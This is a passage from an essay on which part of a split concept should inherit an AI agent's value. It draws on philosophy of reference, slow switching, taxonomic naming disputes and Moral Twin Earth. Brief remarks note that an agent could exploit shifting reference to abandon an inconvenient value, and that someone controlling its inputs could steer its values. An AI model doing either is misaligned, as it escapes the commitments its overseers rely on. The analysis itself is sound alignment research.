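The heir rule has no counterpart to the second phase, because it gives the full value to the subclass that supplies the most information, even if its lead is very narrow. Evans's theory fits a more cautious rule, under which a subclass inherits the value only if it supplies nearly all of the information, and otherwise the value remains unsettled.

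### Groundings and votes

Michael Devitt developed a related theory, which he summarises in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025). The theory relies on groundings, the causal links that form when a speaker perceives an object. A baptism is usually only the first grounding of a name. People add more whenever they use the name while looking at its bearer, and the name's reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes.

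A name would begin to shift to a new bearer only if speakers regularly mistook that person for the old one. In an example of Kripke's, someone sees Jones raking leaves in the distance, takes him for Smith, and says that Smith is raking leaves. The speaker's thought comes from seeing Jones, but after this one mistake the name "Smith" still refers to Smith. Devitt also counts other people's groundings, since speakers borrow names from one another, as Putnam did with "elm".

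Michaelson objects that Devitt and Evans both need a complicated voting scheme that sets how much to discount old uses and how much extra weight to give uses based on perception. Discounting old uses heavily makes names unstable, but if the discount is light, sailors could live on Madagascar for months, use its name every day, and still be saying false things about the mainland.

The choice of discount makes a large difference. Suppose Oscar₁ has lived on Earth for 40 years when someone secretly moves him to Twin Earth. He gains information about the local liquid at a constant rate in both places, and each piece of information loses half its weight every h years. The information from XYZ outweighs the information from H₂O after

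T = h·log₂(2 − 2^(−40/h)) years.

| Time in which old information loses half its weight | XYZ supplies more than half | XYZ supplies nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Never loses weight | 40 years | 360 years |
| 20 years | 16 years | 59 years |
| 10 years | 9.5 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3.3 years |

If old information loses weight at all, XYZ always overtakes H₂O within one half-life of the move, however long Oscar₁ lived on Earth. Requiring nine tenths of the weight would delay the change but create a long period in which neither is the heir. With a half-life of ten years, that period would run from about 17 months to about 32 years after the move.

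### Replies to Evans

Kripke knew about the Madagascar case and suggested that a present intention to refer to a particular thing can override the original intention to preserve reference. Michael Dummett had objected that Kripke's account did not allow for accidental changes in reference. He argued that the account would be false if it required only the intention to preserve reference, and trivial if it also required that intention to succeed.

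In a 1974 discussion that Noonan quotes, Kripke answered that speakers can have two conflicting intentions without realising it. They intend to use "Madagascar" as others did, but also to talk about the island in front of them. If the second intention becomes habitual throughout the community, it takes priority, and tracing the name back beyond that point gives the wrong referent. Kripke admitted that this was vague and required more apparatus than he had developed. His answer would let a value move to a new subclass once a community regularly meant that subclass, but it leaves open how regular the habit must be.

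Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, denies that names ever change their referents. Polo tried to join the sailors' practice, failed, and unknowingly started a new name with the same spelling. The two Madagascars are then like two people called David, who in a sense have different names. On this view, a value attached to the first name never passes to the island, though people may come to hold a new value under the second name. The agent still has to work out which name each of its values is attached to, and it can't do that from the spelling.

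Michaelson himself answers that later events can settle what an earlier use of a name referred to. Events often have properties that depend on what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing partly because a style grew out of them. Similarly, a mistaken use of a name counts as an unintended baptism if it turns out to be the first significant step towards a new practice.

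Michaelson applies this to a simplified history in which the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, who came upon the island around 1500, immediately called it Madagascar. (Dias actually called it Saint Lawrence.) Because a lasting practice followed, Dias's words could refer to the island from the start. Michaelson prefers to say that they belonged to both the old practice and the new one, so they had a referent relative to each.

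This view removes the need to weigh old uses against new ones, but it makes it harder to tell which subclass should keep the value when a concept splits. Which subclass the agent's earlier words referred to may depend on what people do next. If the agent's own habits count, the agent could help make a subclass the referent by continuing to use the old word for that subclass. An agent that wanted to give up an inconvenient value could exploit this.

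### Experiments on unintended change

Koch and Wiegmann tested whether ordinary speakers accept that reference can change by accident. They registered their predictions in advance and ran two online experiments, each with 200 native English speakers. Pilot participants had often confused what was true with what the speaker believed, so they began with a training exercise on the difference. About a quarter of those who took it failed and did not continue.

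In the first experiment, a group from Earth arrives on an uninhabited Twin Earth in 1750. One of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. In the frequent-use version, the group settles there and spends 40 years drinking the liquid, bathing in it and calling it water. In the rare-use version, a side effect of teleportation makes everyone sleep for 40 years. After the 40 years, Mary again says that there is water in the pond. The second experiment used a similar story about a cave containing a substance that looked like salt.

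Koch and Wiegmann counted a change of reference whenever a participant judged the statement false on arrival but true 40 years later.

| | Frequent use | Rare use |
|---|---|---|
| "Water": true on arrival | 16% | 13% |
| "Water": true 40 years later | 40% | 11% |
| "Water": change of reference | 32% | 2% |
| "Salt": true on arrival | 19% | 12% |
| "Salt": true 40 years later | 53% | 16% |
| "Salt": change of reference | 47% | 9% |

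The rare-use results indicate that regular use, not just the passing of 40 years, produced the change. This counts against a theory on which only the baptism and the intention to preserve reference matter. But most participants in the frequent-use "water" condition saw no change. Koch and Wiegmann describe the 32 per cent as a share of all participants in one place and as a share of those who first judged the statement false in another, but it is a minority either way.

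They reply that Evans's theory doesn't predict a complete change after 40 years, because the settlers would still remember Earth. In a follow-up to the "salt" experiment, they asked 100 people who had seen no change whether the statement would ever become true if the settlers' way of life continued for much longer, and 28 per cent said it would. Combined with the participants who had already seen a change, 61 per cent expected the change eventually. This modestly supports Evans, but the follow-up was exploratory.

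The results give even less support to transferring a whole value from one subclass to another. Mary's second statement is true if "water" has come to cover both liquids, so judging it true doesn't imply that H₂O has stopped being water. After frequent use, the share of participants who said that the word meant H₂O alone fell from 73 to 21 per cent, but the other answers available were XYZ alone and both liquids. If the word covered both, H₂O would keep its value. Participants also couldn't say that the word had lost its referent, as it does in Evans's second phase.

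### Slow switching

Philosophers of mind have studied what such a change would be like for the person undergoing it. In a thought experiment that Tyler Burge published in 1988, someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, the usual verdict is that his word "water" at first still refers to H₂O, but gradually comes to refer to XYZ, the local liquid, as he drinks it and talks to local people about it. Philosophers call this slow switching. Oscar doesn't notice the change, and he couldn't detect it merely by thinking about his own thoughts.

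Paul Boghossian (1989) based an argument about memory on this case. If Oscar forgets nothing, he should still know later whatever he knew at first. But after the switch he no longer knows what he used to think about water, because his thoughts are now about XYZ. Since he has forgotten nothing, it seems he never knew what he was thinking. Boghossian was arguing against combining externalism with the view that people know their own thoughts without investigating the world. The same difficulty arises for values, because Oscar might be unable to tell by reflection which liquid he values.

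Replies to Boghossian disagree about memory. Burge holds that memory can preserve the content of an earlier thought, so Oscar on Twin Earth can still remember thinking about H₂O. Peter Ludlow argued that the content of a memory depends on where the person recalls it. Oscar's memory that he loved water as a child would then be about XYZ, which he had not tasted then. If values follow Ludlow's account, Oscar will find no sign of a change when he compares his present values with the ones he remembers, because the switch altered both.

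Philosophers also disagree about whether the new concept replaces the old one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, T. Parent contrasts replacement with addition. On the addition view, Oscar keeps his concept of H₂O and acquires another for XYZ, but he uses the same word for both and can't tell them apart. Addition suits values better in at least one respect, since Oscar could still care about the liquid of his childhood while coming to care about the one he drinks now.

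Jane Heal shows how hard it can be to tell which concept Oscar is using. He might say that he now drinks only water but used to drink water with gin. For the comparison to work, both uses of "water" seem to need to refer to the same liquid. One could start from what he drinks now and conclude that both refer to XYZ, or start from his memory and conclude that both refer to H₂O. Heal adds that a few days after the switch, Oscar would explain "water" using examples from both places, such as last week's bath on Earth and the glass in front of him. She thinks his concept has fully changed when remembered samples from the new environment have become the standard for calling something water.

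Ludlow argued that ordinary switches are common, unlike secret journeys between planets. The plants that Americans call endive and chicory have the opposite names in Britain. An American who loves endive and moves to London may spend years reading about, ordering and discussing "endive" without realising that the word now refers to a different plant.

### Measuring dominance once or continually

An agent could use Evans's test in two ways. It could measure dominance once, when the concept splits, and leave the value with the subclass that is dominant then. Or it could keep counting information about each subclass and move the value whenever a different one becomes dominant.

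Suppose Oscar₁ learns about both liquids after one year on Twin Earth. Forty of his 41 years of information came from H₂O, so H₂O is the heir. If he measures dominance only once, it remains the heir permanently. If he measures continually, without discounting old information, the value moves to XYZ after another 39 years. He has known the difference between the liquids throughout those 39 years and has never decided to stop valuing H₂O.

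The main argument for measuring dominance only once is that information can accumulate for reasons unrelated to value. A conservationist who cares about a pond's frogs might discover that some belong to an invasive species. She has learned most of what she knows from the native frogs, so they are the heir. She then spends ten years studying the invaders to remove them. If she measured dominance continually, the invaders could become the dominant source, and she would have to start protecting them. Continual measurement would also let someone who controlled what an agent encountered change its values deliberately, and this would take less time the more heavily old information was discounted.

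Measuring once prevents only changes after the split. Before the split, the agent can't separate the two sources, so slow switching can alter the result without the agent noticing. If Oscar₁ first learned about the two liquids after 41 years on Twin Earth instead of one, XYZ would be the heir, so what he went on valuing would depend on when somebody happened to tell him. Measuring before the switch would avoid this, but he would have to know when the switch took place, and the test would then give much the same result as one based on the original samples.

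The strongest argument for continual measurement comes from values that grow through acquaintance. Suppose the parents of the swapped babies discover the mistake after a month and exchange the children. Nearly everything each couple knows about "their baby" comes from the child they have just given back. If they measured dominance only once, that child would keep the whole value, even after they had spent twenty years raising the other. With continual measurement, their love would shift to the child they are raising once most of what they know about "their baby" comes from that child.

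But parents who come to love a second child don't have to stop loving the first. Their experience explains why they formed a new value, just as slow switching, on one view, adds a concept, but it gives no reason to remove the old value. Continual measurement under the heir rule would remove it, because only one subclass can hold the value at a time.

Other values shouldn't follow acquaintance at all. Suppose Turnip's village had kept a field for him in case he returned, and the villagers then learned that the hermit was someone else. Having known the hermit for longer would be a poor reason to give him the field, although it might be a good reason to keep visiting him.

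An agent could keep its heir fixed but treat a change in the dominant source as a reason to reconsider. It could then use one of Sanford Goldberg's guidelines for interpreting people after a slow switch. Goldberg gives weight to whether Oscar, once told of the switch, would reject the interpretation that his words are about Twin Earth. The conservationist would deny that she had come to care about the invasive frogs. The American in London, told that the "endive" on the menu is a different plant, might decide that she now likes both.

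## When the tests choose different subclasses

An agent has to choose a test before it can use the heir rule to pick a subclass. The choice matters in the following example, where each of three subclasses is the heir under at least one test.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has earned a reward in 1,000 cases and groups them all under one concept. It then discovers that the cases fall into three kinds, which differ in one measurable feature, such as length, and in how many symbols it takes to define each kind.

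| Subclass | Cases | Position on the feature | Length of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 300 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 200 | 10 | 3 |

The agent met all the Bs first, then the As, then the Cs. The original samples were therefore all Bs, so under the sample test B keeps the value.

B also wins the prototype test. The mean position is

(500·0 + 300·4 + 200·10) / 1,000 = 3.2,

which is 0.8 from B, 3.2 from A and 6.8 from C. With three subclasses, unlike with two, one of them can win merely by lying between the others, even if 70 per cent of the cases belong elsewhere.

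A simple count selects A. So does the exemplar test, which adds up a subclass's similarity to every stored case. Let two cases one unit apart have a similarity of x, between 0 and 1, and two cases d units apart a similarity of x^d. A's total then exceeds B's by

200·(1 − x⁴)·(1 − x⁶),

which is positive for every x. A also beats C for every x, so in this example it doesn't matter how quickly similarity falls with distance.

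For the naturalness test, let a subclass's fit be its share of the cases, and subtract a weight λ times the length of its definition:

- A scores 0.5 − 12λ
- B scores 0.3 − 9λ
- C scores 0.2 − 3λ

A scores highest if λ is below about 0.033, and C scores highest if λ is above that. B never scores highest. The result changes again if the undivided concept is also a candidate. It fits every case, and joining the three definitions with two "or"s gives it a length of 26, so it scores 1 − 26λ. That is higher than A's score whenever A would have beaten C. The undivided concept therefore keeps the value until λ reaches about 0.035, and C takes it above that.

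Under the last test, the subclass that is the dominant source of the agent's information keeps the value. If every case supplies the same amount of information, that subclass is A, which supplies half of the total. But if information loses half its weight with every 200 new cases, C supplies 52 per cent, because the Cs came last. C keeps the value instead of A when the half-life is below about 250 cases.

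This is a mixed split, so the choice of test also changes what the past cases were worth. If the subclasses not selected drop to zero value, a record worth 1,000 points becomes worth 500, 300 or 200, depending on which subclass the test selects.

### After 2,000 more cases

Now suppose the agent meets another 2,000 cases of C before it discovers the split. The mean moves to 23,200 / 3,000, or about 7.7, which is closer to C than to B. C also has 73 per cent of the cases.

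| Test | Heir after 1,000 cases | Heir after 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the mean | B | C |
| Most cases | A | C |
| Greatest total similarity | A | C |
| Fit minus length, λ = 0.01 | A | C |
| Fit minus length, λ = 0.05 | C | C |
| Original samples | B | B |
| Most information, all cases equal | A | C |
| Most information, half-life of 200 cases | C | C |

C becomes the most common subclass with the 301st new case, but it becomes the closest to the mean only with the 1,267th. An agent that discovered the split between those two cases would get different results from the two tests.

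After 3,000 cases, seven of the eight rows favour C, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven use the number of cases and five of them changed only because C had become common. Whether C's becoming common has anything to do with value depends on why the new cases appeared. They would be some evidence of what the people who reward the agent want if those people had started asking for more C, but not if a supplier had merely changed its stock.

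### Splits that happen in steps

The agent might also discover the three kinds one at a time. Say it separates C from the rest after the first 1,000 cases. The mean of A and B together is 1.5, which is much closer to the overall mean of 3.2 than C is, so "A or B" keeps the value. Later the agent learns to tell A from B. If it now measures from the mean of the concept it is splitting, A is 1.5 away and B is 2.5 away, so A keeps the value. If the agent had discovered all three kinds at once, the same test would have selected B.

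Counting cases has the same weakness. Suppose C has one more case, for a total of 1,001, and the agent first separates A from everything else. A has 500 cases and the rest have 501, so the rest keep the value. When the rest split into B and C, B keeps it by 300 cases to 201. A loses the value to B and C combined, even though it is larger than either.

Armstrong found a similar effect in his account of how a reward carries over from one model to a better one. He imagines a training environment in which every red object is a cube and every blue one an egg. In the wider world, colour and shape vary independently. The agent starts in training, notices only colour, and has a reward for each red object. It can reach a full model of the wider world in two ways:

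1. It goes out into the wider world while still noticing only colour. The natural way to extend the reward is to count red objects there too. When the agent later starts to notice shape, it goes on counting red objects.
2. It moves to the wider world and starts to notice shape in a single step. Counting red objects and counting cubes are then equally natural extensions, so the reward splinters.

Two natural steps lead to a definite answer that no single natural step could give. In Armstrong's terms, refactoring a reward twice always gives a refactoring of the original, but it may not be a natural one, even if each step was natural. The definite answer is also unjustified, since the agent settled on colour in the first step only because it couldn't yet see shape.

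Armstrong concludes that an agent should look for ambiguity by comparing its newest model with the one it had in training, without relying on the steps in between. The equivalent for the heir rule is to keep the original 1,000 cases and score all the current subclasses together after each new split. In the example, B would then be the heir under the prototype test regardless of the order in which the agent discovered the three kinds.

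The agent would have to store its old cases, and it could never treat a value as settled. Suppose it had begun by separating B from the other two. The mean of A and C is about 2.9, which is closer to 3.2 than B is, so B would have lost its value. Once the agent could tell A from C, it would have to give the value back to B. By then it might have given up or destroyed every B it had, which is another reason to leave the value of subclasses that lose unsettled instead of setting it to zero.

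### Names that follow a specimen

Biologists face a similar problem when they split a group of organisms and have to decide which part keeps the scientific name. The name stays with the part that contains the group's type, which is a fixed reference point. The type of a species is usually a preserved specimen, and the type of a genus is one of its species.

The type doesn't have to be a good example of the group. For plants, *Article 7* of the International Association for Plant Taxonomy's code describes it as "not necessarily the most typical or representative element". For animals, *Article 61. Principle of Typification* in the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature's code makes the type the standard for applying a name, however zoologists redraw the group's boundaries.

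Biologists' practice of tying a name to a type is close to the sample test with a sample of one. Because the type is a single specimen or species, biologists avoid the problem of mixed samples that arose with jade. But a later author may have chosen the type, so it is not always the first thing anyone called by that name.

The rule nearly changed the name of the most famous laboratory fly. The type of the genus *Drosophila* is *D. funebris*, while *D. melanogaster*, on which geneticists have done much of their research, is the type of the subgenus *Sophophora*. If taxonomists split *Sophophora* off as its own genus, the laboratory fly becomes *Sophophora melanogaster*. To prevent this, Kim van der Linde and six colleagues asked the zoological commission in 2007 to make *melanogaster* the type of the whole genus.

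In *Opinion 2245 (Case 3407)* (2010), the commission voted 23 to 4 against moving the type and printed each member's reasons. Krell, who voted for the move, thought that the most frequently used animal name had to stay the same. Papp thought the name was as important for mankind as *Homo sapiens* and promised to go on using it whatever the commission decided. Fautin, who opposed the move, noted that more species belong to the other subgenera than to *Sophophora*, so moving the type would cause more instability than it prevented. Štys complained that the arguments for the famous name were "purely based on quantitative current use". Several members also objected that nobody had yet published the split, and the ruling leaves the issue open to new proposals.

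Both sides could therefore cite numbers, since *melanogaster* leads by a wide margin in how often people use the name, and the rest of the genus leads in number of species. A frequency test has to specify what it counts, and in this case that choice would have decided the result.

### Acacia and Myrica

Botanists moved the type of *Acacia* from an African species, *A. scorpioides*, to an Australian one, *A. penninervis*, following a 2003 proposal. Under the usual rule, splitting the genus would have left the name with a fairly small group that grows throughout the tropics, and the Australian wattles would have become *Racosperma*. Instead, the name now goes to the mainly Australian group, which has 1,060 species according to WorldWideWattle's *Acacia name issue*, and the tropical group becomes *Vachellia*.

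The 2005 botanical congress in Vienna made the change official although about 55 per cent of the votes were against moving the type. The meeting had agreed that only a 60 per cent majority could overturn a committee's recommendation. Moore, Smith and colleagues (2011) argued in *The Acacia controversy resulting from minority rule at the Vienna Nomenclature Section* that no earlier meeting had let a minority change the code, and they wanted the next congress, in Melbourne, to strike out the change. Smith and Figueiredo (2011) report in *Conserving Acacia Mill. with a conserved type* that delegates there voted by 373 to 172 to accept the code with the change included.

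Botanists have since replaced the voting rule, and a committee's recommendation now needs more than half of the votes, according to IAPT's *Preface* (2025) to the current code. The *Acacia* proposal would have failed under this rule in 2005, so the default for votes without a clear majority determined which group kept the name.

Supporters of the change argued mainly from the number of species that would otherwise need new names. Opponents called this "bean counting". They wanted to know how many people used each name, how many reference works it appeared in, and how much the plants mattered economically. Moore and colleagues point out that botanists had not always decided by the number of species. An earlier proposal would have kept the name *Myrica* for about 40 living and 350 fossil species and moved two temperate species to another genus. The committee declined to recommend it, partly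 because one of those two species is widespread and ecologically important. The botanist Richard Brummitt explained that when the arguments are so evenly balanced, it is best to apply the ordinary rules.

The decisions on *Drosophila* and *Acacia* both favoured the part with more species, although the first kept the existing type and the second replaced it. The decision on *Myrica* favoured the part with fewer species. No fixed ranking of the type and the number of species fits all three decisions.

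The Melbourne meeting also rejected two compromises. Brummitt's proposal would have let up to three genera use the name *Acacia* at once, with a second name in brackets to tell them apart. This resembles strict refactoring, where every subclass inherits. Nicholas Turland's proposal, which lost by 396 votes to 169, would have kept *Acacia* only for the undivided genus and given its parts new names, such as *Austroacacia*, so no subclass would inherit. There are good reasons to reject both for names, since a name shared by three genera is confusing and a name that no species bears is of little use. The first reason doesn't apply to values, because an agent can value three things at once without confusing them.

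### A protected species that split

Legal protection shows the difference. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) allows international trade in species listed in Appendix I only in exceptional circumstances, and in those listed in Appendix II under controls. For decades the treaty listed all African elephants as one species, *Loxodonta africana*. Most populations were in Appendix I, but those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe were in Appendix II.

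Biologists now recognise two species. The savannah elephant keeps the name *L. africana*, and the forest elephant is *L. cyclotis*. If protection had followed the name, forest elephants would have lost their protection when the treaty's members accepted the split.

In CITES's *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2025), the treaty's secretariat asked whether the change would alter the scope of protection, whether it would bring in additional species, and whether it would retain the original intent of the listing. It concluded that listing the two species separately, listing the whole genus, and combining these approaches would all meet the criteria. With separate listings, forest elephants would appear in Appendix I under their own name. The members recognised the two species at a meeting in Samarkand that ended in December 2025, according to Earth Negotiations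 Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).

The secretariat's approach is strict refactoring. The old listing covered both kinds of elephant, so both stay protected, regardless of which is more typical or which one the first zoologists saw. The question about additional species also separates mixed splits from late ones. If a change of name would extend protection to animals the old listing did not cover, the treaty requires a separate proposal to amend the list, and members must decide on the merits whether to protect those animals.

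Even so, the split has practical effects. Trade permits must now give the exact species, although the two species' ivory can be hard to tell apart. Another rule allows some exports of live elephants from the four southern populations only to places within "the species' natural and historical range in Africa", which after the split means the range of the savannah elephant alone. The secretariat expects this to raise doubts in a few places. An agent that lets every subclass inherit would similarly have to check its other rules for references to the old concept.

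### Ways to combine the tests

If an agent needs to choose a single subclass to keep the value, it could try to combine the tests. The most obvious method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each test's score by a weight and adds the results. This always gives an answer and uses every test, but the scores have no common unit.

Take the original 1,000 cases and give equal weight to a subclass's share of the cases, its closeness to the mean and the brevity of its definition. Let brevity be 1 divided by the length, and scale each test's scores so that they add up to 1. The agent still has to turn distance into closeness, and two reasonable formulas give different heirs:

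| Formula for closeness at distance d | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − d/10 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1/d | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.92 |

Adding the sample test creates another problem, because it gives B a score of 1 and the others 0, a far bigger gap than the other tests produce. With the first formula, a weight of 0.03 on the sample test, compared with 1 on each of the others, is enough to make B the heir. A weighted sum can also count the same evidence several times. If it included all the tests that depend on the number of cases, the 2,000 later cases of C would raise C's score in each.

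Strict priority avoids both problems. The agent ranks the tests and uses a lower one only to break a tie in those above it. If the sample test comes first, B is the heir after 1,000 cases and still the heir after 3,000, so nobody can change the agent's values by flooding it with new cases. Biologists use types in roughly this way. But the first few cases then outweigh everything the agent learns later, even if someone mislabelled them. Ties are also rare, so the lower tests would hardly ever matter.

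When a strict rule gives unpopular results, people press for exceptions. Biologists allow them, but the exception for *Acacia* caused a dispute that lasted for years. Moore and colleagues cite recent field guides to African plants that kept using the name in its old sense. An agent with a similar arrangement would need another rule for when to make exceptions, and the hard cases would depend on that rule.

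The most cautious method is to choose a subclass only when all the tests agree. This needs no weights or ranking, but it would often leave the agent without an answer. In the example, the tests disagree after 1,000 cases, and after 3,000 the sample test still selects B while all the others select C. Adding a test also makes agreement less likely, unless it repeats an old one. It would make more sense to require agreement between tests that use different evidence, such as the original samples, the number of cases and the length of the definitions. These tests also disagree in the example, because C has more cases and a shorter definition but the sample test selects B.

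The agent still has to act when the tests disagree. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that when there are several acceptable ways to extend a value, we might take "a conservative mix of them all". One such mix gives each plan the lowest score it would get under any of the candidate subclasses. A plan that produces ten As is worth 10 if A keeps the value but nothing if B or C does, so it scores 0. A plan that produces two each of A, B and C scores 2 whichever subclass keeps the value, so the agent prefers it.

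This protects every candidate, but it can be wasteful. The agent would choose one of each subclass over a hundred As, a hundred Bs and no Cs. A far-fetched candidate could block a plan as easily as a sensible one, so the agent would need a way to exclude far-fetched candidates. It could use the tests for this even when they select different subclasses, by keeping every subclass that at least one test selects. In the worked example, it would keep A, B and C.

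## Whether the referent of a concept should inherit its value

Even if every test selected the same subclass, an agent would need another premise before it could act on the result. At best, the naturalness and causal tests establish that the old concept referred to subclass A and not to subclass B. To conclude that only A keeps the value, the agent has to assume the following:

*An agent that values things under a concept values whatever the concept refers to, and nothing else.*

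The heir rule depends on the words "and nothing else". Without them, the agent could accept that its concept referred to A and still value B as well. A typicality test must also assume that the concept referred only to its best examples, which is usually false. For example, "odd number" refers to 447 as much as to 3.

### Arguments for the premise

Under this premise, a value remains about the same thing when beliefs change. A doctor in 1750 and a doctor today would describe water very differently, but both can want their patients to have clean water. If a value depended on the agent's descriptions instead, every new theory of water would replace the old value with a new one.

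The premise also stops agents from redefining their values when it suits them. Suppose a publisher promises to print only on recycled paper, then learns that the term covers paper made from used paper and paper made from factory offcuts, which is cheaper. If the publisher can pick either subclass, the promise hardly restrains it. Under the premise, the answer depends on what "recycled paper" referred to when the publisher made the promise. But if later use counts, as Michaelson thinks, the publisher could get around this by continuing to call offcuts recycled.

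The premise also fits cases where people say they cared about the real thing all along. Suppose a woman treasures a ring that her grandmother wore, and discovers that a jeweller swapped it for a copy ten years ago. She will probably want the original back, even though she has worn the copy every day since.

But a simpler explanation of her reaction is that she values the ring because her grandmother wore it, and her grandmother wore only the original. Her reason for valuing the ring and the reference of "my grandmother's ring" both pick out the original, so the case can't show which of them determines which ring she values.

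### When reasons and reference come apart

People may value something for a feature that its central subclass lacks. Suppose a gardener likes having ladybirds because they eat aphids, but nearly all the ladybirds in the garden turn out to belong to species that eat mildew instead. The mildew-eaters are the central subclass, since they have the most members, probably supplied the original samples, and are the source of most of what the gardener knows about ladybirds. The gardener still has more reason to protect the few that eat aphids.

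In other cases, every subclass has the feature that matters. Suppose people first used "pain" for a state of humans and other mammals, and the word later came to refer to the process in mammalian brains that produces it. An octopus has a very different nervous system, so even if an injured octopus suffers, its state would not be pain in this sense. But someone who relieves pain because of how it feels would then have the same reason to help the octopus.

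A defender of the premise could reply that people who value warmth for its own sake have no further reason for valuing it. But they may still value it because of one of its features, such as how it feels, and they could use that feature to decide what to value after a split. If they can't identify such a feature, what the concept referred to is some evidence of what they cared about, since people often learn a concept from the things that mattered to them. This evidence is a reason to be more confident that A matters, but the heir rule makes it conclusive.

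### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers have examined the link between reference and value most closely for moral words. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that no definition of "good" in terms of natural properties could be correct, because people can always sensibly ask whether something that meets the definition is good. Causal theories of reference seemed to answer this argument. Water is H₂O, although nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the meaning of "water". Goodness might likewise be a natural property that people have to discover by investigation.

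The philosopher Richard Boyd developed this idea in 1988. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, quote his account, on which a term refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. These mechanisms include ways of recognising clear cases, the spread of true beliefs and deference to experts. Boyd says that the kind then regulates the use of the term. Horgan and Timmons reconstruct his view of moral words as two claims:

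- For each moral term, exactly one natural property causally regulates how humans use it.
- The term refers to that property in every possible situation.

They combine this with David Brink's proposal about which properties these might be. Brink suggested that things are good insofar as they help meet people's needs and wants and support distinctively human capacities.

Horgan and Timmons's counterexample is Moral Twin Earth, a variation on Putnam's planet with a different kind of "water". It works as follows:

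1. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do. They use these words to judge actions and decide what to do, and they usually feel moved to act on their judgments.
2. On Earth, the property that regulates "right" is roughly that of having the best consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, it is roughly that of conforming to certain duties. The difference arises because the twins feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.
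3. If Boyd is right, "right" therefore refers to different properties on the two planets. When a visitor from Earth says that it is right to break a promise to help several strangers, and a twin says that it isn't, both can be speaking the truth.
4. But they seem to disagree. Visitors who learned that the two planets use "water" for different liquids would stop arguing about what water is. Visitors who learned what regulates "right" on each planet would still have something to argue about.

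Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not refer in the way Boyd describes. They call a relativist theory "chauvinistic" if it explains away real disagreements by linking meaning too closely to how one group happens to use a word. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers consider the objection fatal to any naturalist moral realism it applies to.

The same argument works against the heir rule. Suppose people on Earth use "right" both for actions with the best consequences and for actions that conform to duty, and later come to distinguish the two. They then find that consequences regulated their use of the word. The heir rule implies that they should stop caring about duty. But they have learned only a fact about language and its causes, which doesn't answer the arguments for duties such as keeping promises.

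*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) states the practical problem in a way that doesn't depend on what the words mean. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know both what is right in our sense and what is right in the twins' sense, and still have to decide which to act on.

### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example loses its force once someone fills in the details, and that people who take its assumptions seriously have reason to revise their first reaction. It also suggests combining Boyd's kind of realism about moral judgments with the view that the final "ought" a person reaches before acting expresses a commitment and doesn't describe a natural property. People on the two planets can then still be in conflict. This may save the realist, but it gives up the premise the heir rule needs, that what moral words refer to settles what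 to do.

*Good on Twin Earth* treats the argument as a serious challenge but concludes that it is mistaken. It proposes that moral words refer to kinds that are significant for how to live, whereas words like "water" refer to kinds useful in causal explanations. If so, the referent of a moral word deserves the value attached to it. But an agent would have to know which subclass was significant to find the referent, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need the heir rule.

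Dunaway and McPherson (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, reply with reference magnetism. They call a word semantically stable if communities that use it differently still refer to the same thing. Moral words seem more stable than many descriptive words, and Dunaway and McPherson think realists need a single theory of reference that explains why. If a moral property is a strong reference magnet, people on both planets could be talking about it, and at least some of them would have false beliefs about it.

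The formula that subtracts a length penalty from fit shows how this could work. In the following example, the penalty is much larger for duty than for consequences.

| Candidate for "right" | Fit on Earth | Fit on Moral Twin Earth | Penalty | Score on Earth | Score on Moral Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best consequences | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conforming to duty | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

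Duty fits the twins' usage of "right" better, but on both planets the word refers to having the best consequences, because that property is more natural. The twins therefore really disagree with us. H₂O and XYZ, however, are about equally natural, so "water" can refer to a different liquid on each planet.

The stability has limits. If the best consequences fitted the twins' usage only to degree 0.5, that candidate would score 0.4 on Moral Twin Earth and lose to duty. People on the two planets would again be talking about different things, but their dispute would seem just as real.

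The reply also requires moral properties to be unusually natural. This is hard to justify if naturalness means having a short definition in terms of physics, since any such definition of "right" would be enormously long. For readers wary of the metaphysics, Dunaway and McPherson offer an alternative on which the same materials explain why moral words merely appear to be stable.

Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, argues that naturalists need reference magnetism, because a purely causal theory can't determine which of the many properties of good things "good" refers to. But he thinks people who believe goodness is a basic, non-natural property can use magnetism equally well, so it doesn't favor naturalism. Suikkanen considers it hardest to explain how a word refers to only one of two similar properties. For example, people apply "graceful" and "delicate" to many of the same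 things and react to them in similar ways. The subclasses of a single concept are often at least this similar.

Even if magnetism explains how the twins can disagree with us, it gives them no reason to change what they value. In the example, they would learn that they had been talking about the best consequences because that property has a shorter definition. Someone who has kept a difficult promise for years could accept this and still reasonably ask why the length of a definition should make the promise worthless.

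### The typical person

The danger of choosing the most central subclass is clearest for the concept of people. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that record the contexts in which each word tends to appear. Words used in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The embeddings came from more than 630 billion words of mostly English internet text.

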